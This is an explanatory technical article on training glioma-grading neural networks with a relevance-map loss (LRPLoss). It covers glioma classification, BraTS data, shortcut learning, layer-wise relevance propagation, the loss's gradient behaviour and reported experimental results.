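# Training glioma-grading networks on their own relevance maps

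## Glioma grading, relevance maps and the idea of training on them

A relevance loss is a measure of error used to train an image classifier that takes into account which parts of the image the classifier relied on, as well as whether its answer was right. Researchers have tried it on neural networks that grade gliomas, a family of brain tumours, from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Such a network can grade most patients correctly while relying partly on tissue outside the tumour, and ordinary training does not discourage this. The proposed remedy computes a relevance map at every training step, showing how much each pixel contributed to the answer, and raises the loss when the map gives weight to pixels outside the tumour.

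### Gliomas and their grades

Gliomas arise from glial cells, the supporting cells of the brain. Bakas, Reyes and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying the Best Machine Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, call them the most common primary brain malignancies, "primary" meaning that the tumour began in the brain. A glioma's grade describes how aggressive it is, which varies enormously. Under the World Health Organization (WHO) scheme used until 2021, surgery could cure a grade I tumour if the surgeon could remove it, while a grade IV tumour led to death fairly quickly without effective treatment. Glioblastoma, the best-known grade IV glioma, has a median survival of about 15 months, according to a review by Bonato, Nanni and Bertoldo (2025), in *Advancing Precision*.

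Grade also guides decisions about how much of the tumor to remove, whether to use radiation and which drugs to give. But a pathologist assigns the grade from tissue, so it is known only after a biopsy or an operation. Grading networks are meant to give surgeons a good estimate beforehand. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Glioma Grading on Conventional MR Images*, trained one on 113 patients, counting grades II and III as low-grade glioma (LGG) and grade IV as high-grade glioma (HGG). Clinicians often count grade III as high-grade, so the two labels do not mean quite the same thing in every study.

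The whole LGG/HGG split is also older than the classification pathologists now use. The practice of tying a tumour's appearance under the microscope to the patient's outlook goes back to Bailey and Cushing in 1926, and Lian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the complexity of WHO CNS5*, trace how it survived through four WHO editions before genetics began to displace it in 2016. The fifth edition, in 2021, finished the change for the common gliomas of adults. It recognises three types:

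- Astrocytoma with a mutation in an IDH gene, which can be grade 2, 3 or 4.
- Oligodendroglioma, which must have both an IDH mutation and the loss of two particular chromosome arms (1p and 19q), and can be grade 2 or 3.
- Glioblastoma without an IDH mutation, which is always grade 4.

Pathologists now grade within each tumour type and use Arabic numerals, where earlier editions used a single scale across types and Roman numerals. Genetic changes alone can also determine the grade. A diffuse astrocytic tumour without an IDH mutation counts as glioblastoma if it has any of the following: dead tissue, abnormal growth of small blood vessels, or certain genetic changes.

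Some tumours that look low-grade under the microscope are now classified as glioblastomas. Kurokawa, Takami and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5*, cite a cohort of 1,211 patients in which about one in twenty of the glioblastomas (40 of 817) were of this kind. On MRI these tumours tend to have blurred margins and little or no contrast enhancement, and radiologists can easily mistake them for less aggressive tumours. The boundary of the glioblastoma category is still unsettled. A consortium that proposes refinements between WHO editions now advises caution when a TERT promoter mutation is the only molecular evidence for glioblastoma.

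Cases in older datasets have to be relabelled to match the 2021 tumour types. *Integrative bioinformatic and experimental analysis reveals prognostic and immunological roles of MEX3*, a study from January 2026, used cases from the lower-grade glioma and glioblastoma collections of The Cancer Genome Atlas. The researchers had to get the IDH and 1p/19q results from other databases, reassign each case to a 2021 type, and exclude cases without those results from their subgroup analyses. The best-known public set of glioma scans draws on the same two collections. The old labels are good enough for studying relevance losses, where the question is where a network's evidence comes from, but their limits matter a good deal when LGG/HGG accuracy is used to predict clinical usefulness.

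### The scans

A routine brain tumour examination yields four kinds of image, called sequences, from the same scanner.

- T1 shows the anatomy of the brain.
- Post-contrast T1 repeats it after an injection of gadolinium. The contrast agent leaks out of the blood where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, so actively growing tumour lights up.
- T2 makes fluid and swelling bright.
- FLAIR is a variant of T2 that suppresses the signal of the cerebrospinal fluid, so that swelling around the tumour and its infiltrating edge stand out from the fluid-filled spaces nearby.

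A typical high-grade tumour has a bright rim on post-contrast T1 around a dark, dead core, with a wide zone of swelling on FLAIR. Low-grade tumours show little enhancement or swelling. Bakas and colleagues suggest that this is because the blood-brain barrier is less disrupted, so less contrast leaks, and because the tumour may grow too slowly to cause much swelling. Enhancement is therefore a real clue to grade, and it appears inside the tumour, where a radiologist would look for it.

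It is an imperfect clue, though, and other things in the head are bright too. Yang and colleagues used only post-contrast T1 images, cropped to a rectangle around the tumour, and their best network graded 94.5% of test patients correctly. Two patients were misgraded every time. One had a high-grade tumour with several slices that did not enhance, and the network classified it as low-grade. The other had a low-grade tumour near the midline, and Yang and colleagues attributed the error to strong signal from two normal structures, the cavernous sinus (a venous channel at the base of the skull) and the choroid plexus (the tissue that makes cerebrospinal fluid). If that explanation is right, even an image cropped around the tumour contained enough healthy anatomy to change the grade.

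### BraTS

Most of the public work on these scans uses BraTS, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge. Its organisers started it in 2012 at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, because research groups were testing their methods on private data, so nobody could compare the results. *BraTS orchestrator* (2025) says the challenge focused on glioma before surgery for its first nine years and broadened in its tenth. Its purpose was segmentation, which means outlining the tumour automatically. Grading was never the main task, and people who train grading networks on BraTS use the grade labels that came with the scans.

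Each case contains the four sequences for one patient. The organisers align them to a common anatomical template, resample them to a resolution of one cubic millimetre, and remove the skull. Each sequence becomes a block of 240 × 240 × 155 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), which a grading network usually processes as two-dimensional slices.

The set is valuable here for its tumour outlines. One to four people segmented each scan by hand under a shared protocol, and experienced neuroradiologists approved the result. Since 2017 the labels have distinguished enhancing tumour, swollen or invaded tissue around it, and a combined class for dead and non-enhancing tumour. The three classes together make up the whole tumour, and an image that marks those pixels is a tumour mask. Everything outside the mask is background, here mostly healthy brain. This definition counts the swelling as tumour. The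 outlines are less certain for low-grade tumours. Bakas and colleagues acknowledge that specialists disagree about the boundary of these tumours even in the operating room.

The 2019 training set is a common choice for grading. *Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) reports that it contains 259 HGG and 76 LGG cases. A program that answered "HGG" for every scan would therefore be right 77% of the time, and accuracy figures in the eighties should be judged against that baseline.

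BraTS has since grown, from 660 cases in 2020 to 2,040 in 2021 according to Bonato and colleagues. Later editions added other tumour types and scans taken after treatment. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (2026), which builds on the 2025 data, combines glioma with meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) and a cohort from Sub-Saharan Africa.

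### How a network learns a grade

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. A function called ReLU then sets negative results to zero, and pooling layers shrink the picture between convolutions. Early layers respond to simple things such as intensity and edges, later ones to more abstract patterns. At the end, one or more fully connected layers combine everything into one score per class, known as a logit. For grading there are two, $z_{LGG}$ and $z_{HGG}$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

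$$p_{HGG} = \frac{e^{z_{HGG}}}{e^{z_{HGG}} + e^{z_{LGG}}}$$

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network is. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class. If the tumour is high-grade and the network gives HGG a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The training algorithm computes how each weight affects the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

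The loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one bases its output on the tumour and the other on a quirk of the scanner.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Networks readily learn shortcuts, which is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

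The best-documented medical case is the detection of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, the large public collections of COVID-19 X-rays held few or no images of healthy people or of other diseases, so researchers added those from other hospitals' collections. As a result, each class came from different hospitals, with different machines and image styles. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) cites an experiment in which an X-ray's source dataset could still be identified accurately after the lungs had been removed from every image. Networks trained on such mixtures had reported accuracies near 100%, but their performance fell sharply on X-rays from hospitals not represented in the training data.

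A shortcut is harder to detect than ordinary overfitting. An overfitted network has memorised its training images, so it does badly in a routine test on held-out images from the same source. A network that relies on a shortcut passes that test because the held-out images contain the shortcut too. Only an external test, on data from sources not used in training, reveals the problem, and many studies never run one.

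BraTS pools scans from 19 institutions with different scanners and protocols, so scanner and grade may be related, although its classes are not split by hospital as crudely as those in the COVID-19 mixtures. Anatomy may also provide shortcuts. A network could treat a bright choroid plexus as if it were an enhancing tumour, and this would go unnoticed unless someone checked which parts of the scan it relied on.

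### Layer-wise relevance propagation

One way to check is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back to the pixels by dividing the output score among them. The account below follows the equations in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024).

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, which gives every neuron in the network a value. The user then picks one output, say the HGG logit, and sets its relevance to its score and the relevance of all other outputs to zero. Working backwards one layer at a time, the procedure divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and adds up the shares each neuron receives. The relevance values of the input pixels form the heatmap. Positive relevance marks pixels that raised the chosen score, and negative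 relevance marks pixels that lowered it.

What "in proportion" means depends on the rule. Suppose neuron $k$ receives inputs $a_j$ through weights $w_{jk}$, so that its value before the ReLU is $z_k = \sum_j w_{jk} a_j$ (plus a bias term, which can be left aside for now). The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives input $j$ the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\, a_j}{z_k}\, R_k$$

The fractions for any one neuron add up to 1, so the neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. If this holds at every layer, the relevances of all the pixels sum to the output score. This property, called conservation, is why we can speak of a pixel's "share" of an output. In real networks it holds only approximately, because bias terms absorb some relevance.

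LRP-0 divides by $z_k$, which may be close to zero. LRP-epsilon adds a small constant to keep the division stable:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\, a_j}{z_k + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

The constant swallows a little relevance each time, and this also removes some noise from the heatmap. The z-plus rule goes further and counts only positive contributions. Writing $(x)^+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise,

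$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(w_{jk}\, a_j)^+}{\sum_i (w_{ik}\, a_i)^+}\, R_k$$

A single neuron can show the difference between LRP-0 and z-plus. Suppose it has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 1 and −0.5. The first input contributes 2 and the second contributes −0.5, so the neuron's output is 1.5. Suppose the relevance it receives from the layer above is also 1.5. LRP-0 assigns 2/1.5 of this relevance to the first input and −0.5/1.5 to the second, or 2 and −0.5. Z-plus assigns all 1.5 to the first input and none to the second, because only the first contributes positively.

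| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP-epsilon, with ε = 0.1 | 1.875 | −0.469 | 1.406 |
| z-plus | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Input gradient | 1 | −0.5 | conserves nothing |

Both LRP-0 and z-plus conserve the total here, but they describe the neuron differently. The second input held the output down by half a unit, and z-plus leaves no trace of that: the negative evidence has disappeared from the map. Someone who wants to know which pixels supported a diagnosis may not mind. Someone who wants to know whether the background influenced the diagnosis should, since evidence against a class is influence as well. (One detail for anyone reimplementing this: if the neuron were the network's final output, z-plus as Bassi and colleagues write it would start from the sum of the positive contributions, 2, and not from the score of 1.5.)

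The choice of starting output can also hide regions that influenced the classification. Suppose a network scores a scan 3 for HGG and 1 for LGG, which makes the probability of HGG 0.88, and a patch of healthy tissue added nothing to the HGG score but lowered the LGG score by 2. Without the patch, both classes would have scored 3, with a probability of 0.5 each. The patch therefore decided the classification, but a heatmap that starts from the HGG output shows no relevance there. To guard against this, the original network that Bassi and colleagues trained on LRP maps computed one heatmap for every class. This takes little extra computation with two classes but becomes impractical with hundreds.

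### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The input gradient, a simpler alternative to LRP, is the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel. It measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. For the neuron above, the gradients are just the weights, 1 and −0.5, whether the first input is 2 or 200. LRP instead measures how much each input contributed to the output. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 2 and −0.5, the same values as LRP-0, and the match also holds for whole networks built from ReLU layers. In practice, these products are noisy in deep networks. Bassi and colleagues found that training on LRP-epsilon maps converged stably in very deep networks where training on gradient-times-input maps did not.

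Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, near the network's output. It weights each map by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. By that layer, pooling has often reduced an image 224 pixels wide to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers a block of about 32 × 32 pixels. The heatmap is easy to compute and read, but it is so coarse that a small tumour may fit inside one cell along with a good deal of healthy brain.

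### From reading the map to penalising it

For most of their history, heatmaps were used only to inspect networks after training. A researcher would run LRP or Grad-CAM on a finished network, see the relevance spread over the wrong part of the image, and then have to decide how to respond. Collecting cleaner data is slow, and nobody may know which feature to remove. Another option is to erase the background before the classifier receives the image. This works and has been a standard precaution with chest X-rays, but a second network then has to outline the lungs or the tumour for each new patient, which makes the system larger and slower.

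The alternative is to put the heatmap into the loss. If every step in computing the map is differentiable, the training algorithm can work out how each weight affects the map, just as it does for the prediction, and can shift the weights to change it. A mask supplies the standard to compare the map with. The total then has two parts, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

$$L = (1 - P)\, L_{class} + P\, L_{map}$$

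Here $L_{class}$ is the cross-entropy, $L_{map}$ grows with the relevance that falls on the background, and $P$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of $L_{map}$ relative to $L_{class}$. The mask and the map are needed only in training. The trained network has the same structure as an ordinary one, runs at the same speed, and takes only a scan as input.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross et al., 2017) trained models on their own explanations, using input gradients as the explanation. An annotator marked the parts of the input that should not matter, and the loss penalized large gradients there. A later method, the Guided Attention Inference Network, used Grad-CAM maps instead. Each method has the limits of the explanation it uses. Penalizing gradients makes the output insensitive to small changes in the background, which is a weaker condition than making it independent of the background. A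 penalty on Grad-CAM maps can be no more spatially precise than Grad-CAM's grid.

In 2020 Sun and colleagues used LRP to train networks for few-shot classification, where a network must learn to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. They were particularly interested in the harder case where the new images come from a different domain. Their method computed LRP relevance during training and used it to emphasise the features that mattered most for the prediction, which helped the networks generalise better. The relevance came from the network rather than from expert annotations, so the method amplified whatever features the network already relied on. This is reasonable when the aim is to generalise from few examples, but it would be a poor defence against shortcuts, because it would amplify any shortcut the network had learned.

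Researchers have since combined these two lines of work in relevance losses for medical images, using LRP as the explanation and an externally supplied mask as the standard. LRP is practical for this because its rules are differentiable and one heatmap takes about as long to compute as an ordinary backward pass. Bassi and colleagues used the weighted sum above to push relevance out of the background in chest X-rays and photographs. The corresponding proposal for gliomas, LRPLoss, divides the cross-entropy by the share of relevance inside the tumour. Masks take the most work to produce in all such methods, but BraTS was built for segmentation and already has one for every training case.

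## What the glioma relevance loss rewards

Šefčík and Benešová trained a small convolutional network to tell LGG from HGG on BraTS slices, and its accuracy was reasonable. They then ran BiLRP, a relative of LRP that shows which features make two images similar in a network's internal representation, and found that the network relied on areas with little connection to the tumour. In response, they designed LRPLoss, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. They wanted the loss to make the network favour tumour tissue without barring it from using anything else.

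### The tumour relevance score

The loss depends on a single number per image, the tumour relevance score. LRP produces a relevance map for the image, and two sums summarise it. $R_{mask}$ is the relevance inside the tumour mask, and $R_{brain}$ is the relevance in the rest of the brain, excluding the tumour. The score is the tumour's share of the total:

$$S = \frac{R_{mask}}{R_{mask} + R_{brain}}$$

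If 26 units of relevance fall inside the tumour and 74 fall elsewhere in the brain, $S$ is 0.26.

LRP starts from the output neuron of the true grade, so on a misgraded scan the map shows the evidence for the true grade rather than the predicted one. Šefčík and Benešová leave the choice of LRP rule open, but if a rule produces both positive and negative relevance, they count only the positive. Healthy tissue that lowered the score of the true grade therefore has no effect on $S$.

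Neither sum includes relevance outside the brain. This may be harmless, because BraTS scans are black there and the common LRP rules assign no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. But if preprocessing shifts the pixel values to have a mean of zero, the black area becomes non-zero and can then receive relevance. Langkammer and coworkers in Graz, who also compute heatmaps during training, found that features outside the brain tissue were crucial to a classifier of neurological disease.

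In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) apply the same fraction to ordinary photographs. They call it the Energy Pointing Game score and compute it with boxes drawn around objects. They note that it does not depend on how relevance is distributed inside the marked region. By contrast, a loss that compares the heatmap with the mask pixel by pixel pushes the network to fill the whole region evenly, including any background that the annotator enclosed by mistake. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results with the pixel-by-pixel loss worsened markedly, while results with the fraction hardly changed. This is encouraging for low-grade gliomas, whose borders are uncertain. But because the fraction ignores how relevance is distributed, a glioma network can also get a perfect score by placing all its relevance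 on the swelling, or on one spot in the tumour.

The score depends heavily on the size of the tumour. If a network spread its relevance evenly over the brain, $S$ would equal the fraction of the brain that the tumour occupies in that slice. A score of 0.26 therefore shows that relevance is concentrated in the tumour if the tumour fills a tenth of the brain, but not if it fills a quarter. Šefčík and Benešová also tried a version that divides each sum by the area of its region. For the tumour that fills a tenth of the brain, the average relevance per unit of area is about three times higher inside the tumour than outside it, and the normalised score is 0.76. An even spread would give 0.5 for a tumour of any size. They dropped this version because they judged that the plain fraction described the property better, but they give no figures for the comparison.

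### One training step

A training step with LRPLoss goes as follows.

1. The network receives a slice with three channels (T1, T2 and FLAIR) and outputs a probability for each grade. Comparing these with the label gives the cross-entropy, $C$.
2. LRP runs backwards from the true label's neuron and assigns relevance to every pixel.
3. The program adds up the positive relevance inside and outside the mask and computes $S$.
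4. It divides the cross-entropy by a power of the score:

$$L = \frac{C}{S^k}$$

5. The optimiser computes how each weight affects $L$ and adjusts the weights to lower it.

Šefčík and Benešová trained networks with $k$ = 1, 2 and 3, where a higher $k$ penalises relevance outside the tumour more heavily. Since $S$ cannot exceed 1, dividing by it can only raise the loss, and $L$ equals the plain cross-entropy when all the relevance lies in the tumour. A slice with no tumour has $S = 0$ and no defined loss, so the method in this form cannot learn from healthy slices. The training slices were those with the largest tumour area, so the problem did not arise.

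### The gradient

The loss value matters less than its gradient, because the gradient is what changes the network. Both $C$ and $S$ depend on the weights, so the product rule applied to $C \cdot S^{-k}$ gives

$$\nabla L = S^{-k}\,\nabla C \;-\; k\,C\,S^{-k-1}\,\nabla S$$

The $\nabla C$ term is the ordinary classification gradient multiplied by $1/S^k$. The new term, $\nabla S$, has a minus sign, and training moves the weights against the gradient, so this term pushes the score up, towards more relevance in the tumour. The strength of this push is $k\,C/S^{k+1}$. It grows when the score is low, which is desirable, but it is also proportional to $C$, so it fades as the network becomes confident of the right grade.

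The table compares how much the loss would fall for three images if their heatmap scores rose from 0.26 to 0.36. The last column shows the fall for an additive loss, $C + \lambda(1 - S)$, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Probability of true grade | $C$ | LRPLoss at $S$ = 0.26 | LRPLoss at $S$ = 0.36 | Saving | Saving with additive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 8.86 | 6.40 | 2.46 | 0.10 |
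| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.67 | 1.93 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The loss does almost nothing to shift relevance towards the tumour in images that the network already grades confidently, whatever their heatmaps look like. It has the strongest effect on misgraded images, where the heatmap explains the grade that the network did not predict.

Methods of this kind more often add the penalty to the classification loss in a weighted sum. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives such a sum as their general objective, with another weighted term to regularize the explanations, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes losses of the same form. Rao and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times their fraction from the classification loss. In all these losses, the weight of the term that favours the marked region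 does not depend on how well the network classifies the image.

The drawback is having to choose $\lambda$. Rao and colleagues trained each configuration with three values, from 0.0005 to 0.005 for this loss, and kept each model unless another outperformed it on every measure. They found that improving localisation usually lowered accuracy somewhat when the test images resembled the training images. Bassi and colleagues report that a heavier weight on the heatmap makes a network more resistant to background bias but may slow its training. Dividing by the score avoids $\lambda$, although $k$ is a similar setting. It also lets the penalty shrink once the classification problem is solved, which may help if the mask misses useful tissue.

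LRPLoss pushes the network towards the tumour less as cross-entropy falls, which looks like a serious weakness against shortcuts, because shortcuts make a network confident on its training images. Suppose a scanner artefact in the background identifies the high-grade cases and the network picks it up early. Cross-entropy on those cases drops to nearly zero, and the push towards the tumour drops with it. The additive loss would keep penalising background relevance in the same images until the network changed. LRPLoss can prevent a shortcut only if its early push makes the network rely on tumour features before it learns the shortcut.

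LRPLoss also puts the most pressure on the heatmap early in training, when the classifier is still bad and its explanations make little sense. Such explanations caused trouble for Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) in *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*. Their method rescales internal features by a factor between 0 and 2 according to their LRP relevance, classifies the image again with the rescaled features, and adds the cross-entropies of the two predictions. Unlike LRPLoss, it never penalises a relevance score. When they trained on the second prediction alone, two of their three kinds of network converged poorly because the early explanations interfered with training. Šefčík and Benešová nevertheless saw accuracy rise earlier with LRPLoss, so the effect on a glioma network may be mild.

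A network can also lower LRPLoss without changing how relevance is distributed across the image. Suppose the logit of the true grade exceeds the other by 2.3, which makes $C$ about 0.096. If training doubles the weights of the last layer, the gap becomes 4.6 (ignoring bias terms) and $C$ falls to 0.010. Every relevance value doubles as well, but $S$ is a ratio and does not change, so the loss falls almost tenfold. Moving all the relevance into the tumour, starting from a score of 0.26, would have cut the loss by a factor of 3.8 with $k = 1$. With $k = 3$ the factor would be 57, but tripling the logits would reduce the loss even more. Once a network grades its training images correctly, it can easily reduce this loss by growing more confident, and ordinary cross-entropy training already pushes in that direction.

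### Dividing by the score reweights the images

The factor $1/S^k$ in front of the classification gradient gives some images more weight than others, even without the push towards the tumour.

At a score of 0.26, the classification gradient is 3.8 times its normal size with $k = 1$, 15 times with $k = 2$ and 57 times with $k = 3$. Adam, the optimiser that Šefčík and Benešová used for their own network, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which would largely cancel a factor common to all images. It doesn't cancel differences between images, so an image with half the score of another gets twice the weight at $k = 1$ and eight times at $k = 3$.

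Because the score depends on tumour size, much of this extra weight goes to small tumours. If the network spreads its relevance evenly across each of two slices, one with a tumour filling 20% of the brain and the other 5%, the small tumour gets four times the weight of the large one at $k = 1$ and 64 times at $k = 3$. At $k = 3$, a few slices can dominate a batch. The area-normalised score would have given the two slices equal weight, which is a reason to prefer it apart from how well it describes the heatmap.

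Reweighting could help or hurt accuracy. Small tumours may be difficult cases that the network needs more training on, or they may be slices with little usable signal. If one grade tends to have smaller tumours or lower scores, the loss also shifts the balance between the classes. BraTS already has more than three HGG cases for every LGG case, which Šefčík and Benešová offset by taking different numbers of slices per class. So a change in accuracy under LRPLoss is weak evidence that better focus caused it. A useful control would keep the weights $1/S^k$ without training the network to raise $S$.

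### Whether the gradient passes through LRP

That control is easy to create by accident, because the push towards the tumour exists only if the training software differentiates through the relevance map. The LRP rules allow this, but the software has to record every operation of the LRP pass and then backpropagate through them to the weights.

If a program instead computes the heatmap with a separate tool and hands the resulting score to the loss as a plain number, $\nabla S$ is zero as far as the optimiser is concerned. What remains is

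$$\nabla L = S^{-k}\,\nabla C$$

The loss pushes the network harder to grade low-scoring images correctly, by whatever features work, but doesn't push it to move its relevance. If a background shortcut makes an image easy to grade, the extra weight could even strengthen the shortcut. Meanwhile, the heatmaps look normal, and the reported loss still rises when relevance leaves the tumour.

Rao and colleagues encountered this problem with B-cos networks, which are designed to provide their own explanations. The explanations were mathematically differentiable, but the original code excluded part of the calculation from gradient tracking, so they had to write a version that could be differentiated twice. Bassi and colleagues likewise built their LRP implementation so that the gradient of the heatmap loss reaches the classifier's parameters.

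Šefčík and Benešová do not say which of the two their program did. They describe computing the relevance, forming the score and putting it into the loss, which fits both. Their stated aim of forcing the network to concentrate on the tumour requires the full gradient, and the higher scores they measured are easier to explain with it. But reweighting alone can also change what a network learns, so the higher scores do not prove that the program used the full gradient. Anyone with the training code could check quickly by changing one weight slightly, recomputing the whole loss with a fresh heatmap, and comparing the change in loss with the change predicted from the program's gradient.

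How LRPLoss should be classified depends on whether the gradient passes through the relevance score. *IMPACTX* (2025) cites a survey that describes four ways to use explanations in training: changing the data or its distribution, changing the network's intermediate features, adding terms to the loss, and modifying the gradient. With the full gradient, LRPLoss belongs with the methods that change the loss, although it divides the loss rather than adding a term to it. If the score is treated as a constant, LRPLoss is closer to changing the data distribution, because giving an image four times the weight is much like showing it four times as often.

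### Why the score falls late in training

In their second experiment, Šefčík and Benešová tracked the score on validation images during training. With LRPLoss, it started well above the level of ordinary training and later declined, but it stayed higher on average. They attribute the decline to cross-entropy dominating the penalty in later iterations, because the penalty matters less once the network has enough information from the relevant part of the image.

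The formula supports part of this. The push on $S$ shrinks as $C$ shrinks, so late in training little stops the score from drifting on images that the network grades confidently. At $C = 0.01$, a fall in the score from 0.36 back to 0.26 raises the loss by about 0.01.

"Dominating" is harder to defend, because the classification push shrinks too. Write $p$ for the probability of the true grade. The pressure to widen the gap between the two logits is $(1-p)/S^k$, and dividing the push on $S$ by it gives

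$$\frac{k\,C}{(1-p)\,S}$$

For a coin-flip image, with $C = 0.69$, the ratio $C/(1-p)$ is about 1.4. For an image graded with 99% confidence it is about 1.0. The balance therefore moves towards classification by less than a third over the whole course of learning, and then stops moving. Cross-entropy does not take over on a confident image. Both pressures fade together, and the images that are still uncertain steer the shared weights. (With an additive penalty the balance tips the other way, since the classification pressure fades and the penalty does not.)

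A small cross-entropy also does not show that the network used the relevant part of the image. Memorising the training slices would lower $C$ just as well. Memorisation is a plausible contributor here because the loss acts on training images, while the published curve shows validation images. The push could have vanished on the training set while the network's predictions for new patients were still uncertain.

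Recording $C$ and $S$ for each training image would distinguish these explanations. If the fading push is responsible, the score should stay steady on images that remain difficult and fall on each other image only after that image's cross-entropy has become small. If the score also falls on the difficult images, either training on other images is changing the shared weights in ways that move relevance away from the tumour, or the gradient never passed through LRP.

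## What the glioma experiments found

In *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification*, Šefčík and Benešová (2021) trained a small network of their own with LRPLoss. At its strongest setting, the loss nearly doubled the share of relevance inside low-grade tumours and tripled it inside high-grade ones, while accuracy hardly changed. At the mildest setting, relevance shifted less and accuracy rose by seven points. They also tried the loss on another group's network, where it sped up early learning but left the final accuracy about the same.

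### The data and the first warning sign

The study used BraTS scans from 260 patients with high-grade gliomas and 76 with low-grade gliomas. BraTS publishes labels only for its training set, so the images used for evaluation had to come from the same 336 people. Šefčík and Benešová used the slices with the largest tumour area and balanced the number of slices from each grade. Their network has four convolutional layers, each with a ReLU and a pooling step, followed by two fully connected layers. To slow overfitting, they randomly rotated and flipped the slices and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

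The BiLRP inspection that prompted LRPLoss was part of a larger tool. The tool compares a scan's activations in each hidden layer with those of a set of reference scans and picks the closest matches. BiLRP then draws lines between the features that the scan shares with each match. The network focused mainly on areas other than the tumours. If it had learned to recognise tumours, most lines should have run from tumour to tumour.

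BiLRP alone can't show whether the grade depends on anything outside the tumour, because a hidden layer holds information that the final layers may ignore. Two scans could match in the shape of their fluid-filled spaces even if the grade depended only on the tumour. The ordinary LRP maps are better evidence because they start from the grade output. In the network trained with plain cross-entropy, only 26% of the positive relevance in LGG images and 22% in HGG images lay inside the tumour. How bad this is depends on how much of the brain the tumours filled, which the study does not report.

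### The missing contrast images

The network's three input channels were T1, T2 and FLAIR. Šefčík and Benešová apparently left out post-contrast T1, which BraTS has for every patient, because they list it separately from T1 when they describe the dataset.

That is a strange choice for grading, since a bright rim after contrast injection is one of the clearest signs of a high-grade tumour. Banerjee, Mitra and colleagues (2019) faced the same choice in *Deep Radiomics for Brain Tumor Detection and Classification from Multi-Sequence MRI*, when they adapted networks that accept only three channels, and found that post-contrast T1 worked better than plain T1 alongside T2 and FLAIR. Without post-contrast T1, the scans still show swelling, dead tissue and the tumour's size and outline, but not where the blood-brain barrier has broken down.

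Leaving out the contrast images probably lowered accuracy for every version of the loss, so it does not make the comparison between them unfair, but it does make the results harder to generalise. LRPLoss pushed the network towards a region where the best evidence was missing, which may be why greater focus improved accuracy so little. The loss might therefore work better with contrast images, but an ordinary network might then find the bright rim unaided, leaving less for the loss to correct. Adding these images as a fourth sequence would be an easy way to find out.

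### Experiment 1: four versions of the loss

In the first experiment, Šefčík and Benešová trained the same network four times, changing only the loss. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the network finds and the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. The table gives the average F1 score over the two classes, weighted by class size.

| Loss | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Tumour relevance score, LGG | Tumour relevance score, HGG |
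|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| LRPLoss, $k$ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LRPLoss, $k$ = 2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| LRPLoss, $k$ = 3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Relevance moves into the tumour with every increase in $k$, for both grades. Accuracy peaks at $k = 1$ and returns to the baseline at $k = 2$, even though the HGG score makes its largest jump between those settings, from 0.36 to 0.61. If focusing on the tumour made this network accurate, that jump should have raised accuracy. It seems more likely that accuracy varies by several points from run to run for reasons unrelated to focus. Mild pressure might instead remove distractions while strong pressure interferes with learning the grade, but then $k = 3$ should do worse than $k = 2$, and it does slightly better.

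The three networks trained with LRPLoss have an average accuracy of 0.75, three percentage points higher than with plain cross-entropy. The average gives a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 0.79 at $k = 1$, because picking the best of three results favours the luckiest network.

None of the three settings in the table lowered accuracy. This is a good result for the method, because a penalty strong enough to put almost two thirds of the HGG relevance inside the tumour, as at $k = 3$, could easily have ruined the classifier. Šefčík and Benešová fairly describe the improvement in accuracy as slight.

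They also suggest that the larger rise in the HGG score could mean that the loss helps the network detect features of the more aggressive tumours. This is hard to assess because they don't report accuracy for each grade. The larger rise could also come from the wide swelling around high-grade tumours, which is bright on T2 and FLAIR and lies inside the BraTS masks. Under many LRP rules, brighter pixels can receive more relevance, so the network may just have had more bright tissue inside the mask to use.

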